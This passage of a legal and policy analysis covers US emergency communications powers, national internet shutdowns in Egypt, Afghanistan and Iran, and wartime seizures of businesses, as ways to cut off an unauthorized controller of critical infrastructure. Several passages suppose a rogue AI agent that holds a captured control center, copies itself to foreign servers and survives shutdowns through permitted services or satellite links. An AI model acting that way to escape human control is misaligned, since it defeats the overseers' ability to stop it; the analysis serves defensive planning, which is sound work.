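The Communications Act's definition of wire communication supports a broad reading. It covers sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection", including the facilities and services incidental to doing so. Most internet traffic fits that definition for most of its journey. Subsection (d) also applies to "any facility or station", whether or not a carrier owns it, and the House committee in 1941 specifically had in mind wires that belonged to other businesses. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, reads the section broadly in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, treating mobile networks as radio and the internet as wire.

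In a 2012 article, Opderbeck argues for a narrow reading. Taken literally, subsection (c) would cover anything that runs on electricity, because it refers to devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". He argues that Congress cannot have meant this, because the same sentence is about suspending FCC rules and so must refer to equipment the government already regulates. The FCC itself was unsure in 2009 how far it could regulate internet services. Opderbeck therefore calls the Senate committee's conclusion "a dramatic and unprecedented assertion of authority".

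His argument works well against a literal reading of subsection (c) but less well against subsection (d), the one that covers wires, because (d) puts the power to suspend FCC rules in one clause and the powers to close and to take over facilities in two others that do not mention the rules.

In his 2013 article, Opderbeck treats the danger as more serious and connects it to net neutrality, the policy of forbidding internet providers to discriminate between kinds of traffic. The FCC claimed wide authority over the internet to impose this policy, and Opderbeck warned that campaigners who welcomed the claim might also be giving the president emergency powers over the internet. That link has since weakened. A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's latest net neutrality rules in January 2025, and the technology writer Karl Bode, in *net neutrality*, called the policy "dead as a doornail" in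 August 2026.

Internet providers are now harder to classify as carriers, which matters most for subsection (a) because it binds only a "carrier" subject to the act. Subsection (d), which covers the closing of wire facilities, does not depend on that term, so it probably still extends to the cables and switching equipment that carry internet traffic. A nationwide shutdown would be much harder to defend in court, because it would silence a great deal of lawful speech and because judges today tend to look for clear language before they find so large a power in an old statute.

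### What counts as a war

Even on the broad reading, the president needs a war or a threat of war to close wire facilities, and the act defines neither term. *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* (CERL, 2025), by the communications researcher Matthew Conaty, examines the same problem in subsection (a). FCC regulations do not clarify the terms, because they define a wartime emergency as a crisis that permits the president to use the war powers in section 706.

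Conaty expects judges to defer to the president. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court held that courts could not review a claim that the president had merely exceeded or abused his discretion in using the wartime telephone powers. During the Korean War, another court let the FCC reassign radio bands for civil defense without the usual public consultation. These cases give Conaty's view less support than they appear to. The 1919 dispute was about telephone rates, and Congress had declared the war, so the Court did not have to decide whether a president can activate the powers by calling something a war.

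Conaty also fears that a president could use subsection (a) to slow websites and forums considered hostile. The subsection allows the president to give essential messages priority over others, but does not mention blocking any. Prioritizing some traffic delays the rest on a crowded network, but would have little effect on a network with spare capacity. Conaty proposes tying "war" to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on committing troops to hostilities, and adding protection for free speech and a fast route to the federal appeals court in Washington.

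A bipartisan bill in 2020 would have restricted the president's powers under all of Section 706. According to *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, the president could have acted only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means. An order would have lapsed after 12 hours unless the president notified congressional leaders, and 48 hours after that notice unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it, including a quarter of the minority party. The government would have had to compensate providers and their customers for a shutdown.

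The 48-hour limit would make it hard to sustain a shutdown ordered on a pretext. It could also end a justified shutdown too soon, since engineers may need more than two days to clear an intruder out of a network, and legislators would have to assemble and vote while communications were down. The bill allowed for this by letting congressional leaders extend the deadline. It did not pass, and the U.S. Code's *War powers of President*, checked in April 2026, lists no substantive change since 1951.

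### A mobile network, a fiber exchange and a cloud region

Suppose a president wants to close a mobile phone network, a building where internet companies connect their fiber-optic cables, and a cloud region, which is a cluster of data centers where customers rent computing power.

The mobile network is the easiest case. Its towers are radio stations, so subsection (c) applies and a proclaimed national emergency is enough. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* also lists cellular providers among the companies covered. It is less certain whether the government could run the network under the same subsection, because the towers depend on cables and switching centers, which are wire facilities. Shutting down the towers would cut off the phones, but a department that wanted to keep calls going would probably also need subsection (d),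 which requires a threat of war.

For the fiber exchange, the president would need subsection (d) from the start. Subsection (c) can be used without proclaiming a threat of war, but it allows the closing only of radio stations and of navigational devices that emit between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles. The light in a fiber-optic cable is also electromagnetic radiation, but its frequency is around 200 million megacycles. Subsection (d) fits the exchange well, since the building exists to join cables together. The main uncertainty is the trigger, especially whether an attack by criminals, or by software that no government sent, can amount to a threat of war.

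The cloud region is the hardest case. It contains a lot of communications equipment, and its customers reach it by cable. But its main business is computing, and if an internet connection were enough to make a building a "facility for wire communication", every office and most homes would qualify too. *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws*, written about a different dispute, warns that contorting the Communications Act to deal with AI could vastly expand the FCC's powers, and the same objection applies here. A president would have a stronger legal case for closing the cables that lead into the region. That would cut customers off from the machines inside, but the machines would keep running.

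In the case of the captured electricity control center, section 706 could also be used mainly to close cables. The human intruders of version B and the automated agent of version C both send their commands over communications lines. The companies that own those lines are presumably willing to close them, and they do not need to know whether a person or a program is at the other end. But the center's own staff would also lose remote control and would have to send people to the substations, and any malicious software already inside the center would remain. In version A, the defiant owner's staff are in the building, so closing the lines would stop them from switching distant equipment but would not remove them from the control room.

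### Cutting wireless service under SOP 303

The government has a separate procedure for cutting off mobile phones, Standard Operating Procedure 303. According to a lawyer quoted in Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks*, officials shut off cell service in New York after the London bombings of July 2005 because they feared a similar attack there and wanted to stop anyone from setting off a bomb by phone. They had no procedure for this at the time, so they wrote Procedure 303.

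The National Communications System, a federal body that planned for emergency communications, approved SOP 303 on March 9, 2006. Most of what the public knows about the procedure comes from EPIC, a privacy organization that sued to obtain the text. State homeland security advisers or officials at the Department of Homeland Security decide whether to cut service. A national coordinating center then asks a "series of questions" to determine whether a shutdown is necessary, and coordinates any shutdown with the phone companies. The procedure also covers restoring service.

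The New American's *DHS Ordered to Explain Secret Plan to Shut Down Phone Service* quotes court papers that describe SOP 303 as a "unified voluntary process". If that description is accurate, the procedure depends on the companies' cooperation and creates no power to compel them. A willing carrier could act quickly if terrorists were using its network, or even if intruders had entered its office systems, as long as its engineers could still switch off the towers. If a carrier refused, the government would have to turn to section 706 or another law.

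Local officials can also cut service without any national procedure. In August 2011, managers of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in San Francisco turned off cell service in four stations for three hours to prevent a protest over a fatal police shooting. People on the platforms could not make calls, even to emergency services.

That episode led EPIC to request the text of SOP 303 in July 2012. The Department of Homeland Security first replied that it could not find any such records. A district court ordered the department to release the document in November 2013, but an appeals court reversed that decision in February 2015. Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015) summarizes the ruling as allowing the government to withhold law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life, without having to identify who would be in danger. The department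 released a redacted version in July 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016. The full list of questions officials must answer before cutting off a city's phones is still secret.

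## National internet shutdowns

In a national internet shutdown, a government orders all or most of its country cut off from the internet. Egypt, Afghanistan and Iran have done this. Lawyers still disagree about whether section 706 would allow it in the United States. Campaigners also count smaller closures as shutdowns. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) gives the usual definition, an intentional disruption that makes electronic communications inaccessible or effectively unusable for a particular population or place. This covers both a district that loses mobile data for a day and a country that loses almost all internet access for three months.

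### How a state turns a network off

A government usually starts by ordering license holders to stop service. In Afghanistan in September 2025, the telecom regulator and the communications ministry gave the order, and the main providers warned their customers before it took effect, according to Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown* (2025). The operators had tried to negotiate with the government and failed (Internet Society, 2025).

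Engineers can then carry out the order in several ways:

- They can switch off or unplug the equipment, or cut its power. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, point out that this usually requires people on site, and the sites may be far apart. Cutting the electricity supply needs no help from the telecom company, but it also stops everything else in the area that lacks backup power.
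- They can withdraw routes. Networks constantly tell one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, using a system called the Border Gateway Protocol. When a network withdraws these announcements, the rest of the internet no longer knows where to send traffic for it.
- They can filter traffic at the border. The routes stay up, but equipment at the international gateway discards the data that arrives.
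- They can cut mobile service alone. Iran did this at night during the protests of 2022, for about 100 hours in total. It left fixed lines running to limit the economic damage, according to Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*.

Withdrawing routes and filtering traffic are the fastest ways to shut down the internet over a large area because engineers can do both remotely. Filtering also lets the state make exceptions. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) explains that Iran would have become completely unreachable if it had withdrawn its main routes, as Egypt did in 2011. By leaving them up, Iran could give chosen users full access while blocking everyone else.

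A government can shut down the internet more easily in a country with few providers and few gateways. In Egypt, a handful of large companies had international connections, and most or all of the undersea fiber circuits led to a single building, the Ramses Exchange. Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), and a research institute runs the only other main gateway. In a country with hundreds of independent providers and dozens of border links, the government would have to deliver and enforce far more orders, and a single provider that disobeyed could carry traffic for others.

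### Who may order a shutdown

India has unusually detailed rules. According to *Rules for Temporary Suspension of Telecommunication Services*, by the law firm Khaitan & Co, section 20(2)(b) of the Telecommunications Act 2023 lets the government temporarily suspend service in a public emergency, for public safety, to protect India's sovereignty and integrity, or to prevent incitement to an offense. Rules that took effect on November 22, 2024 set out the procedure.

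In India, the home secretary, the senior official of the home ministry, or the equivalent state official can issue a suspension order, according to the text on Legitquest, a legal database. If the home secretary cannot act in time, a central government official of at least joint secretary rank may issue the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours, according to the legal news site SCC Online. The government must publish each order with its reasons, area and duration, which cannot exceed 15 days. A review committee must meet within five days, and the cabinet secretary, India's most senior civil servant, chairs the central one, according to Drishti IAS, a site for civil service candidates.

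The review of shutdown orders is the weak point. In *A Draft to Disconnect* (2024), a critique of the draft rules, the Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the review committee might consist of officials from the same branch of government that issued the order. The committee would hear only from the authority that issued the order, not from anyone who lost service. The foundation also noted that India's Supreme Court ruled out indefinite suspensions in the *Anuradha Bhasin* case. The 15-day limit respects that ruling, but it applies to each order, and officials can presumably issue another.

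India's grounds for a shutdown, such as "public safety", are broad enough to cover an unauthorized controller whether it is a firm, a hacker or a program. Officials would not have to determine which it is before acting, whereas they might have to under section 215A of the US Federal Power Act.

Judges have set a firmer limit in West Africa. In 2025 the court of the regional bloc ECOWAS declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) credits this and several other court victories to African campaigners. Unlike India's committees, the court is outside the control of the government whose order it reviews. But Rosson and Anthonio recorded no shutdown in Senegal in 2025, so the ruling evidently came too late to shorten the one it condemned, though it may discourage others.

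Afghanistan is close to the other extreme. The Taliban government said it wanted to "prevent immorality", and the shutdown was to last "until further notice". An order like that requires no finding of an emergency and has no end date.

### Egypt, Afghanistan and Iran

Governments rarely publish details of their shutdowns, so researchers measure them from outside. They record which routes networks announce, send test messages (probes) to see which addresses answer, and track the volume of traffic. *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025) uses data from Cloudflare, a company that delivers web content worldwide. *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (IODA, 2025) adds probing results from a monitoring project at Georgia Tech. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) tracks the second Iranian shutdown with traffic data from the network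 company Kentik. Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, summarizes the probing results of Dainotti and colleagues for Egypt.

| | Egypt, January 27, 2011 | Afghanistan, September 29, 2025 | Iran, January 8, 2026 | Iran, February 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Withdrawing routes | Cutting fiber service and withdrawing routes | Filtering at the gateway | Filtering at the gateway |
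| Speed | About 2,500 of 2,928 address blocks vanished within 20 minutes | Two-thirds of announced address space vanished within 20 minutes | Traffic took just over two hours to fall to almost nothing | Most traffic stopped at 07:06 UTC and some of the rest at 11:47 |
| What remained | 1% of probes got an answer, against 16–17% normally | Probing measure below 5% | About 3% on the probing measure | Less than 1% of normal traffic |
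| Source | Dainotti and colleagues; Lantern | Belson; IODA | Aceto and colleagues | Madory |

The speeds are only roughly comparable, because the Egyptian and Afghan figures measure routes and the Iranian ones measure traffic. The speeds also leave out the time each government took to decide. Localized disruptions began in Iran on December 29, ten days before the national shutdown, and the Taliban had been cutting fiber service province by province since mid-September.

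Egypt's shutdown lasted more than five days. Networks reconnected about as quickly as they had disconnected. The first routes reappeared at about 09:30 GMT on February 2, and background traffic from the country had nearly returned to its earlier level half an hour later. The shutdown did not stop the protests, and Dainotti and colleagues suggest it may have brought more people into the streets.

Afghanistan's first nationwide internet shutdown also stopped telephone service, and flights in and out of the country ceased, according to Madory (2025) in *Afghanistan Downs Internet to "Prevent Immorality"*. Traffic from Kabul disappeared about half an hour after traffic from other regions, possibly because the mobile company Afghan Wireless lost its connection more gradually than its competitors.

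In January 2026 Iran went further than Egypt had. It cut international traffic, mobile phones, landlines, the unrestricted SIM cards of privileged users and its own domestic network, according to Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026). Traffic began to return on January 18, and by January 27 service was partial and heavily filtered. The government cut the connection again a month later, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes.

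*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates the full start of this second shutdown to March 1 and puts its length at 86 days. The start date is a day later than Madory's because the study relied on daily scans for computers that respond. At the lowest sustained level, the scans found 10,000 to 11,000 Iranian machines, about 1% of the usual 935,000. The blocking ended in a single step on May 26. Within about 18 hours, some 430 address blocks became reachable from all five test locations, which suggests that one authority controlled the change.

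Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also show that a shutdown is easy to misjudge. Between 80% and 88% of Iran's address blocks remained in the global routing tables throughout, so anyone who watched only the routes would have missed it. After each restoration, the scans seemed to find more than three million machines, over three times the normal number, but most of them did not exist. Equipment at the gateway was sending identical replies for whole blocks of addresses, including some that cannot belong to any single device. Officials who had cut off an unauthorized controller would face a similar problem if they relied on one kind of measurement to confirm that the cut had worked.

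### Counts and costs

Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Conflict triggered 125, more than any other cause. The count combines technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts, and it includes blocks on single platforms, so it doesn't reliably show how many people lost service. India's shutdowns are almost all regional, often affecting a single district, but each counts the same as a national blackout.

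Estimates of the cost differ widely. Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, put the worldwide cost for 2024 at $7.69 billion, from 167 shutdowns lasting 70,451 hours in total. It includes blocks on social media, but stops counting a long-running block after a set period, such as a year for Myanmar's block on X, on the assumption that users have moved to other platforms. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns*, a running tracker, estimated a loss of about $463 million in gross domestic product in the year to July 2025, from 134 shutdowns lasting 31,513 hours in total.

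The sixteenfold difference between the two totals is too large to result from their different periods, which overlap by only about half a year. Top10VPN counted a little over twice as many hours, at an average cost of about $109,000 an hour, compared with roughly $15,000 for the Internet Society. Most of the gap therefore comes from the value each places on an hour without service, which depends partly on the countries and services it counts. Neither total would help much in estimating the cost of disconnecting a single hub.

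### What stayed connected

No government in these cases cut every link, because each kept some open on purpose and could not reach others. A leak of 1% hardly matters to a government trying to silence a population, but an automated controller, such as the agent in version C of the captured control center, might need only one working connection.

Governments tend to spare institutions they depend on. One Egyptian network kept all 83 of its address blocks online for the first four days, possibly because its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks. The government disconnected it too on January 31. The Taliban cut fiber service in Kandahar earlier in September, but officials soon restored links for key government offices, banks and customs posts.

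Iran turned such exceptions into a system. After the January shutdown, its list of permitted services included Google search, ChatGPT and the code-sharing site GitHub. A pilot program at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce gave businesses access if they verified their identity in person, registered fixed internet addresses and signed a pledge not to misuse the connection. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) reports that during the second shutdown, officials and government allies had "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access, while state-backed phone companies sold an "Internet Pro" service to a limited group.

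Checks like these establish who applied for a connection, but not who or what uses it later. People in Iran shared their privileged access with others, and the government reportedly cracked down on this in mid-March. An automated agent that had taken over a computer in a permitted office would have the same access as the office. If the agent ran on a commercial AI model, it might be able to reach the model through a permitted chatbot or store its own code on a permitted code-sharing service.

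The operator of a hub is also likely to be on any list of exceptions to a shutdown. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of the machines that stayed reachable through the worst weeks belonged to infrastructure, including the core of a mobile network, data centers, the state's backbone network and TIC's own gateway, while few belonged to ordinary users. If a control center were captured, a government that followed this pattern might disconnect millions of homes and leave the center online.

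Foreign routes are harder for a state to close. On the day of the Afghan shutdown, a few blocks of Afghan IP addresses stayed visible through Pakistan's state telecom company and an American firm. In Iran, the content delivery company ArvanCloud appeared to stay online, but about 98% of the routes to it led to sites outside the country and never crossed the Iranian gateway. The video company SabaIdea kept 5 of its 15 address blocks reachable because a foreign network carried them. An AI agent with copies of itself on servers abroad would lose only the copies behind the gateway.

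Satellite links avoid the gateway. Activists have smuggled about 50,000 terminals for the Starlink satellite service into Iran since 2022. The government responded with jamming, which at times destroyed up to 80% of the data in some areas but had little or no effect elsewhere. It also passed a law that treats using Starlink as espionage, punishable by death. Such threats can deter people but not a software agent, though the agent would still need a terminal that was already there or a person willing to install one. Governments are blocking satellite internet more often. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 such shutdowns in 2025, up from four the year before.

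Machines inside a country can still communicate with one another after a complete cut at the border. Iran built its National Information Network partly so that domestic services could continue without a connection to the outside world. In January it cut that network too, which stopped those services.

The Egyptian shutdown is the most direct evidence of how software that acts without instructions behaves when a country is disconnected. Dainotti and colleagues monitored a large block of mostly unused internet addresses, which receive almost no traffic that anyone requested. Computers in Egypt infected with Conficker, a worm that searches for new computers to infect by itself, kept sending traffic during the outage. Some were on networks that still had routes, and others could apparently send data out but not receive it. On January 31, a group of hijacked computers under remote command, known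 as a botnet, began a worldwide scan. Infected machines in Egypt joined only after the country had reconnected, presumably because they could not receive commands until then. Software already running inside a captured control center could likewise keep operating after its outside links were cut.

Slowing a network may affect software even less. In the first days of January 2026, before the full shutdown, the web traffic from Iran that Cloudflare classed as human fell to about 35% of its peak, while the share from bots rose. Aceto and colleagues link this to unreliable connections, which frustrate people but have less effect on automated programs. A public holiday on January 2 may explain some of the drop, and Cloudflare distinguishes people from bots imperfectly. Still, degrading a network seems a poor way to weaken an automated controller, because the people trying to remove the controller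 would probably be affected first.

### Silencing people and removing a controller

The governments that shut down the internet in Egypt, Afghanistan and Iran mostly wanted to stop people from organizing, studying or reporting what was happening. They succeeded if most of the population could not communicate, and the operators who carried out the orders still controlled their own equipment. None of these governments was trying to take one hub away from an unauthorized controller. The shutdowns show that a state can disconnect most of a country within minutes or hours, but not that it can find and close the last link a determined controller is using. Proposals to shut down the internet worldwide to stop a dangerous AI would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

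Some governments say their shutdowns are aimed at drones or foreign attackers. Russia has linked many of its disruptions to alleged drone threats, according to Access Now (2026), a digital rights group that counts shutdowns each year. In June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran said it was preventing cyberattacks. It gave similar reasons in 2026, but they are hard to reconcile with the exceptions it made. The Tehran sociologist Javadi Yeganeh complained that military officers and diplomats kept full access, although they seemed more likely targets for cyberattacks than ordinary citizens.

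Pars Oil & Gas, a state-owned Iranian energy company, provides a closer parallel to removing a controller from a hub. From January 11, 2026, it withdrew its own routes at about five every afternoon and restored them at eight the next morning. Madory, who noticed the pattern, does not give the company's reasons. The case shows that an operator can take one organization off the public internet without disconnecting anyone else, as long as the operator still controls its own routers, which may not be true in versions B and C.

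## Taking possession of a business

If a government cannot count on an operator to obey, it can seize the business and direct it while the owners keep their title. The state rarely brings its own workforce. An official takes charge of the existing staff, who keep doing their jobs.

Seizure goes further than an emergency order because an official can act in the company's place. If the managers refuse to buy fuel or sign a contract, the official can do it for them. Between 1917 and 1952, American presidents used this power on railroads, telephone companies, factories, a retailer and steel mills. Britain gave its ministers a similar power over steelmakers in 2025.

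### The first day

A seizure starts with a signed order that identifies the property and names someone to hold it. President Woodrow Wilson signed one for the railroads on December 26, 1917. He relied on a 1916 law that let the president take over transportation in wartime, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. Wilson's proclamation (1917) made William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, Director General of Railroads and set the transfer for noon on December 28. McAdoo then legally possessed the railroads "without further act or notice", so no official had to visit each depot.

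The official then tells the managers what to do, which may simply be to keep running the business as before. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, called on the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States.

The railroad proclamation, Truman's steel order and the British act of 2025 have much in common:

| | What changes | What usually stays the same |
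|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The government's representative can overrule the directors and managers | Managers run the business until they hear otherwise |
| Contracts | The representative can make new ones or direct the company to make them | Existing contracts remain in force, in the company's name |
| Money | The representative can redirect spending, and in the American cases can stop dividends | The company collects its revenue and pays its staff and creditors |
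| Entry | Officials may come in, under the British act by force if necessary | Staff report to their usual posts |
| Ownership | The owners can no longer direct how the company uses the assets | The owners keep their shares |

Creditors may also lose some of their rights. Wilson let people keep suing the railroads, but they needed McAdoo's consent to seize railroad property for a debt, so a lawsuit alone could not take a locomotive out of service.

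To an ordinary employee, a business under government possession can look much the same as before. Time described the Chicago plant of the retailer Montgomery Ward under government possession in the 1940s. Typists filled out orders, trucks took on parcels, and all but the most senior executives initialed memos in their offices. But federal agents patrolled the building, and the bulletin boards carried notices that no one could be fired without the government's approval. When a junior executive tore one down, the agents handcuffed him and took him to jail.

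### Railroads and telephones

The government took possession of the railroads two days after Wilson's proclamation, but took nine days to do the same with the telephone and telegraph companies. Congress authorized the seizure of those companies on July 16, 1918, Wilson issued the telephone proclamation on July 22, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson took control at midnight on July 31.

These intervals show when legal possession changed, but they are weak evidence of how fast a government could overcome resistance. Wilson told the directors, officers and employees of both industries to carry on business as usual, in their companies' names. The same people ran the trains and switchboards before and after the deadline, so the government had little reason to hurry.

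The US government could move faster against a single firm. In 1941, Air Associates, which made aircraft parts, refused to cooperate with federal mediators in a labor dispute. According to the US Army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), the War Department recommended seizure on October 30. President Roosevelt issued the order within hours, and an Army Air Forces colonel took possession the next morning.

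### Managers who refused

Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen American companies that the government seized during labor disputes in the Second World War. In most cases management cooperated and ran the plant as the government's agent, but Sewell Avery, the chairman of Montgomery Ward, did not cooperate.

Avery had defied an order from the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that settled wartime labor disputes, to extend a union's contract. On April 25, 1944, Roosevelt told the Commerce Department to seize the company's Chicago properties. An under secretary went to see Avery the next morning, later joined by a US marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers. Avery still would not leave, so on April 27 two soldiers carried him out of the building in front of a press photographer.

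Removing Avery from his office achieved little, because he could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. In a Gallup poll, about 60% of Americans called the seizure a mistake. The government gave the properties back in less than two weeks, after the workers held a new union election.

A strike in Detroit led to another seizure that December, and this time Roosevelt sent the Army. Major General Joseph Byron left Avery at his desk and took the office next door, according to Time's *The Army's Here Again*. For a day the general's staff had to use a pay telephone down the hall while Army specialists installed a switchboard. Company officials refused to hand over the books, so officers searched for them. Fairchild and Grossman add that the Army dismissed store managers and senior supervisors who refused to cooperate. It also seized several sites that had no part in the dispute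 but that the business needed to operate.

By the end of the week Avery was still coming to the office but had nothing to do. The Army had taken over the records and subordinates he used to run the company, and losing them weakened him far more than being carried out of the building had. He regained control when the government returned the company in October 1945, and promptly canceled the union terms the Army had put into effect, according to Time's *Experiment Querulous*.

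In another case of refusal, the Army brought in an outside company to run the plant. In August 1942 it seized S. A. Woods, a Boston manufacturer of artillery shells whose president and vice president had rejected a labor board ruling. The two men held a controlling interest, so the Army could not expect the shareholders to replace them. In late September it decided to hire the Murray Company of Texas, a maker of cotton-processing machinery, which ran the plant until the end of the war.

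Before the first Montgomery Ward seizure, War Secretary Henry Stimson pleaded with Roosevelt not to use soldiers as shop clerks. The War Department argued that a civilian agency should take over businesses unrelated to the war. It gave way in December 1944 only because the Commerce Department had already tried and failed.

### The steel mills in court

Roosevelt could point to a wartime statute that authorized seizures. Congress let it expire after the war, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which replaced it, allowed the president to seek a court order suspending a strike for up to 80 days but not to seize the employer. When steelworkers threatened to strike during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's mills anyway. The case that followed, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, is still the leading American decision on the subject. The opinions, which FindLaw reproduces, give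 most of the dates:

- April 4, 1952: The steelworkers' union announces a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.
- April 8: Truman orders the seizure a few hours before the strike is due, and Sawyer takes possession at once.
- April 9: Truman reports the seizure to Congress. He sends a second message on April 21, but Congress takes no action.
- April 30: A federal district judge orders Sawyer to give up the mills. The appeals court suspends that ruling the same day.
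- May 3: The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case, and sets argument for May 12.
- June 2: The Court rules against Truman by six votes to three, according to Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site.

The ruling came 55 days after the seizure, which is very fast for the Supreme Court but slow for an emergency. The appeals court's stay had left the government in possession even after a judge ruled against it. Similarly, in 1945 a district court held that the seizure of Montgomery Ward the previous December was illegal, but it left the Army in place during the appeal, which the government won. Owners who challenge a seizure may therefore have to wait months to get their property back, even if they are right.

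Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed seizures. It called the procedure in one of them, the since-lapsed Title II of the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

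Courts and lawyers have made more use of a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

- Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges a seizure has a heavy burden.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
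- The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress had no power over the subject.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had provided other ways to obtain supplies or deal with strikes and Truman had used none of them. Justice Felix Frankfurter added that Congress had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits, and that in 1947 it had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants where workers were on strike.

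Under Jackson's scheme, a president who seized a telephone network after proclaiming a threat of war would have a strong legal position, because section 706 expressly authorizes it. Seizing an electricity control center would be harder to justify. Government lawyers could argue that the "emergency measures" in section 215A of the Federal Power Act include taking possession, or at least that Congress has left the question open. The owner could reply that Congress authorizes seizures explicitly when it wants to, and that it has let the general power to requisition facilities lapse. The legality of a seizure may also depend on how long the president intends to keep control. Frankfurter expressly left undecided whether a president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

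### British Steel

In Britain, ministers who lack a power can sometimes get one within a day. In April 2025 the Chinese company Jingye, which had bought British Steel in 2020, planned to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe in northern England, the last in the country that make steel from raw materials. The government recalled Parliament on Saturday, April 12, and the bill became law the same day, according to Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2024-26*.

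The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) lets a minister give a notice to a steel company that has stopped, or might stop, using certain assets in England, if the minister thinks continued use is in the public interest. The company and its directors must then follow the minister's directions, which can require them to run the equipment in a particular way, hire people, appoint officers, make payments or refrain from starting insolvency proceedings.

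If the company disobeys, or the minister sees a risk that it will, the minister may do anything the company itself could do to keep the assets in safe use. That includes entering the site by force, stopping the company from selling the assets, signing contracts and paying wages. The law treats these acts as the company's own unless the minister specifies otherwise in writing, so suppliers can keep dealing with the same customer. Ghazi notes in *Anything but Ironclad* that the government could order the raw materials the furnaces needed.

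The minister can require anyone on the premises, or anyone who has dealings with the company, to give reasonable help. A person who refuses without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison, while those who obey are protected from lawsuits over what they did. An engineer who gets conflicting orders from the owner and the government therefore has a good reason to follow the government's.

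The government took operational control of British Steel in 2025 and directed its Scunthorpe plant for about 15 months without acquiring any shares in the company. In May 2026, it introduced a second bill that allowed ministers to transfer a steel company's shares or property to the state, and the bill received royal assent in July. Kirka (2026) reported in *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* that the government nationalized British Steel on July 16, when the company employed about 2,700 people at Scunthorpe.

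### Paying the owner

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Justice William Douglas reasoned in the steel case that even a temporary seizure of a plant is such a taking. He concluded that only Congress can make a seizure lawful, because no other branch can raise the money to compensate the owner.

The duty to pay seldom delays possession, because American seizure laws have usually let the government take the property first and settle the sum later. Wilson told McAdoo to open negotiations with the railroads "as soon as may be" after taking control. The government was to maintain each company's property and guarantee it roughly its average annual operating income over the three years to June 1917. The total eventually came to just over $1 billion, according to the magazine Financial History (2024). Congress let the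 president set the amount for the telephone companies, under the 75% rule it later copied into section 706.

A promise of payment can make a seizure harder to stop. Courts do not normally issue an injunction when money would make up for the harm, and Truman's lawyers argued that the steel companies could recover their losses in a later lawsuit. The argument failed partly because earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful taking. A government with a clear statute and a clear duty to pay would have a stronger argument against returning the property immediately.

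The less generous British act of 2025 allows ministers to pay compensation and set up a scheme for it, but does not oblige them to do either. They can also recover the costs of running the assets from the company or others in its corporate group. After the nationalization in 2026, the government promised an independent evaluation of whether to pay Jingye anything. Jingye, which says it invested more than £1.2 billion, complained that the compensation on offer was "virtually zero" and began consultations under an investment treaty, according to the Chinese state media report *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (Global Times, 2026). The state has kept possession of the furnaces throughout the dispute. Jingye was still demanding compensation on August 25, according to *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international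 investment* (Arnoldi, 2026).

Compensation may still influence a government before it acts. A treasury that expects a large bill might prefer an emergency order, which leaves most of the costs with the operator. Foreign investors may also notice how the state treats a company like Jingye.

### Workers who obey and know the plant

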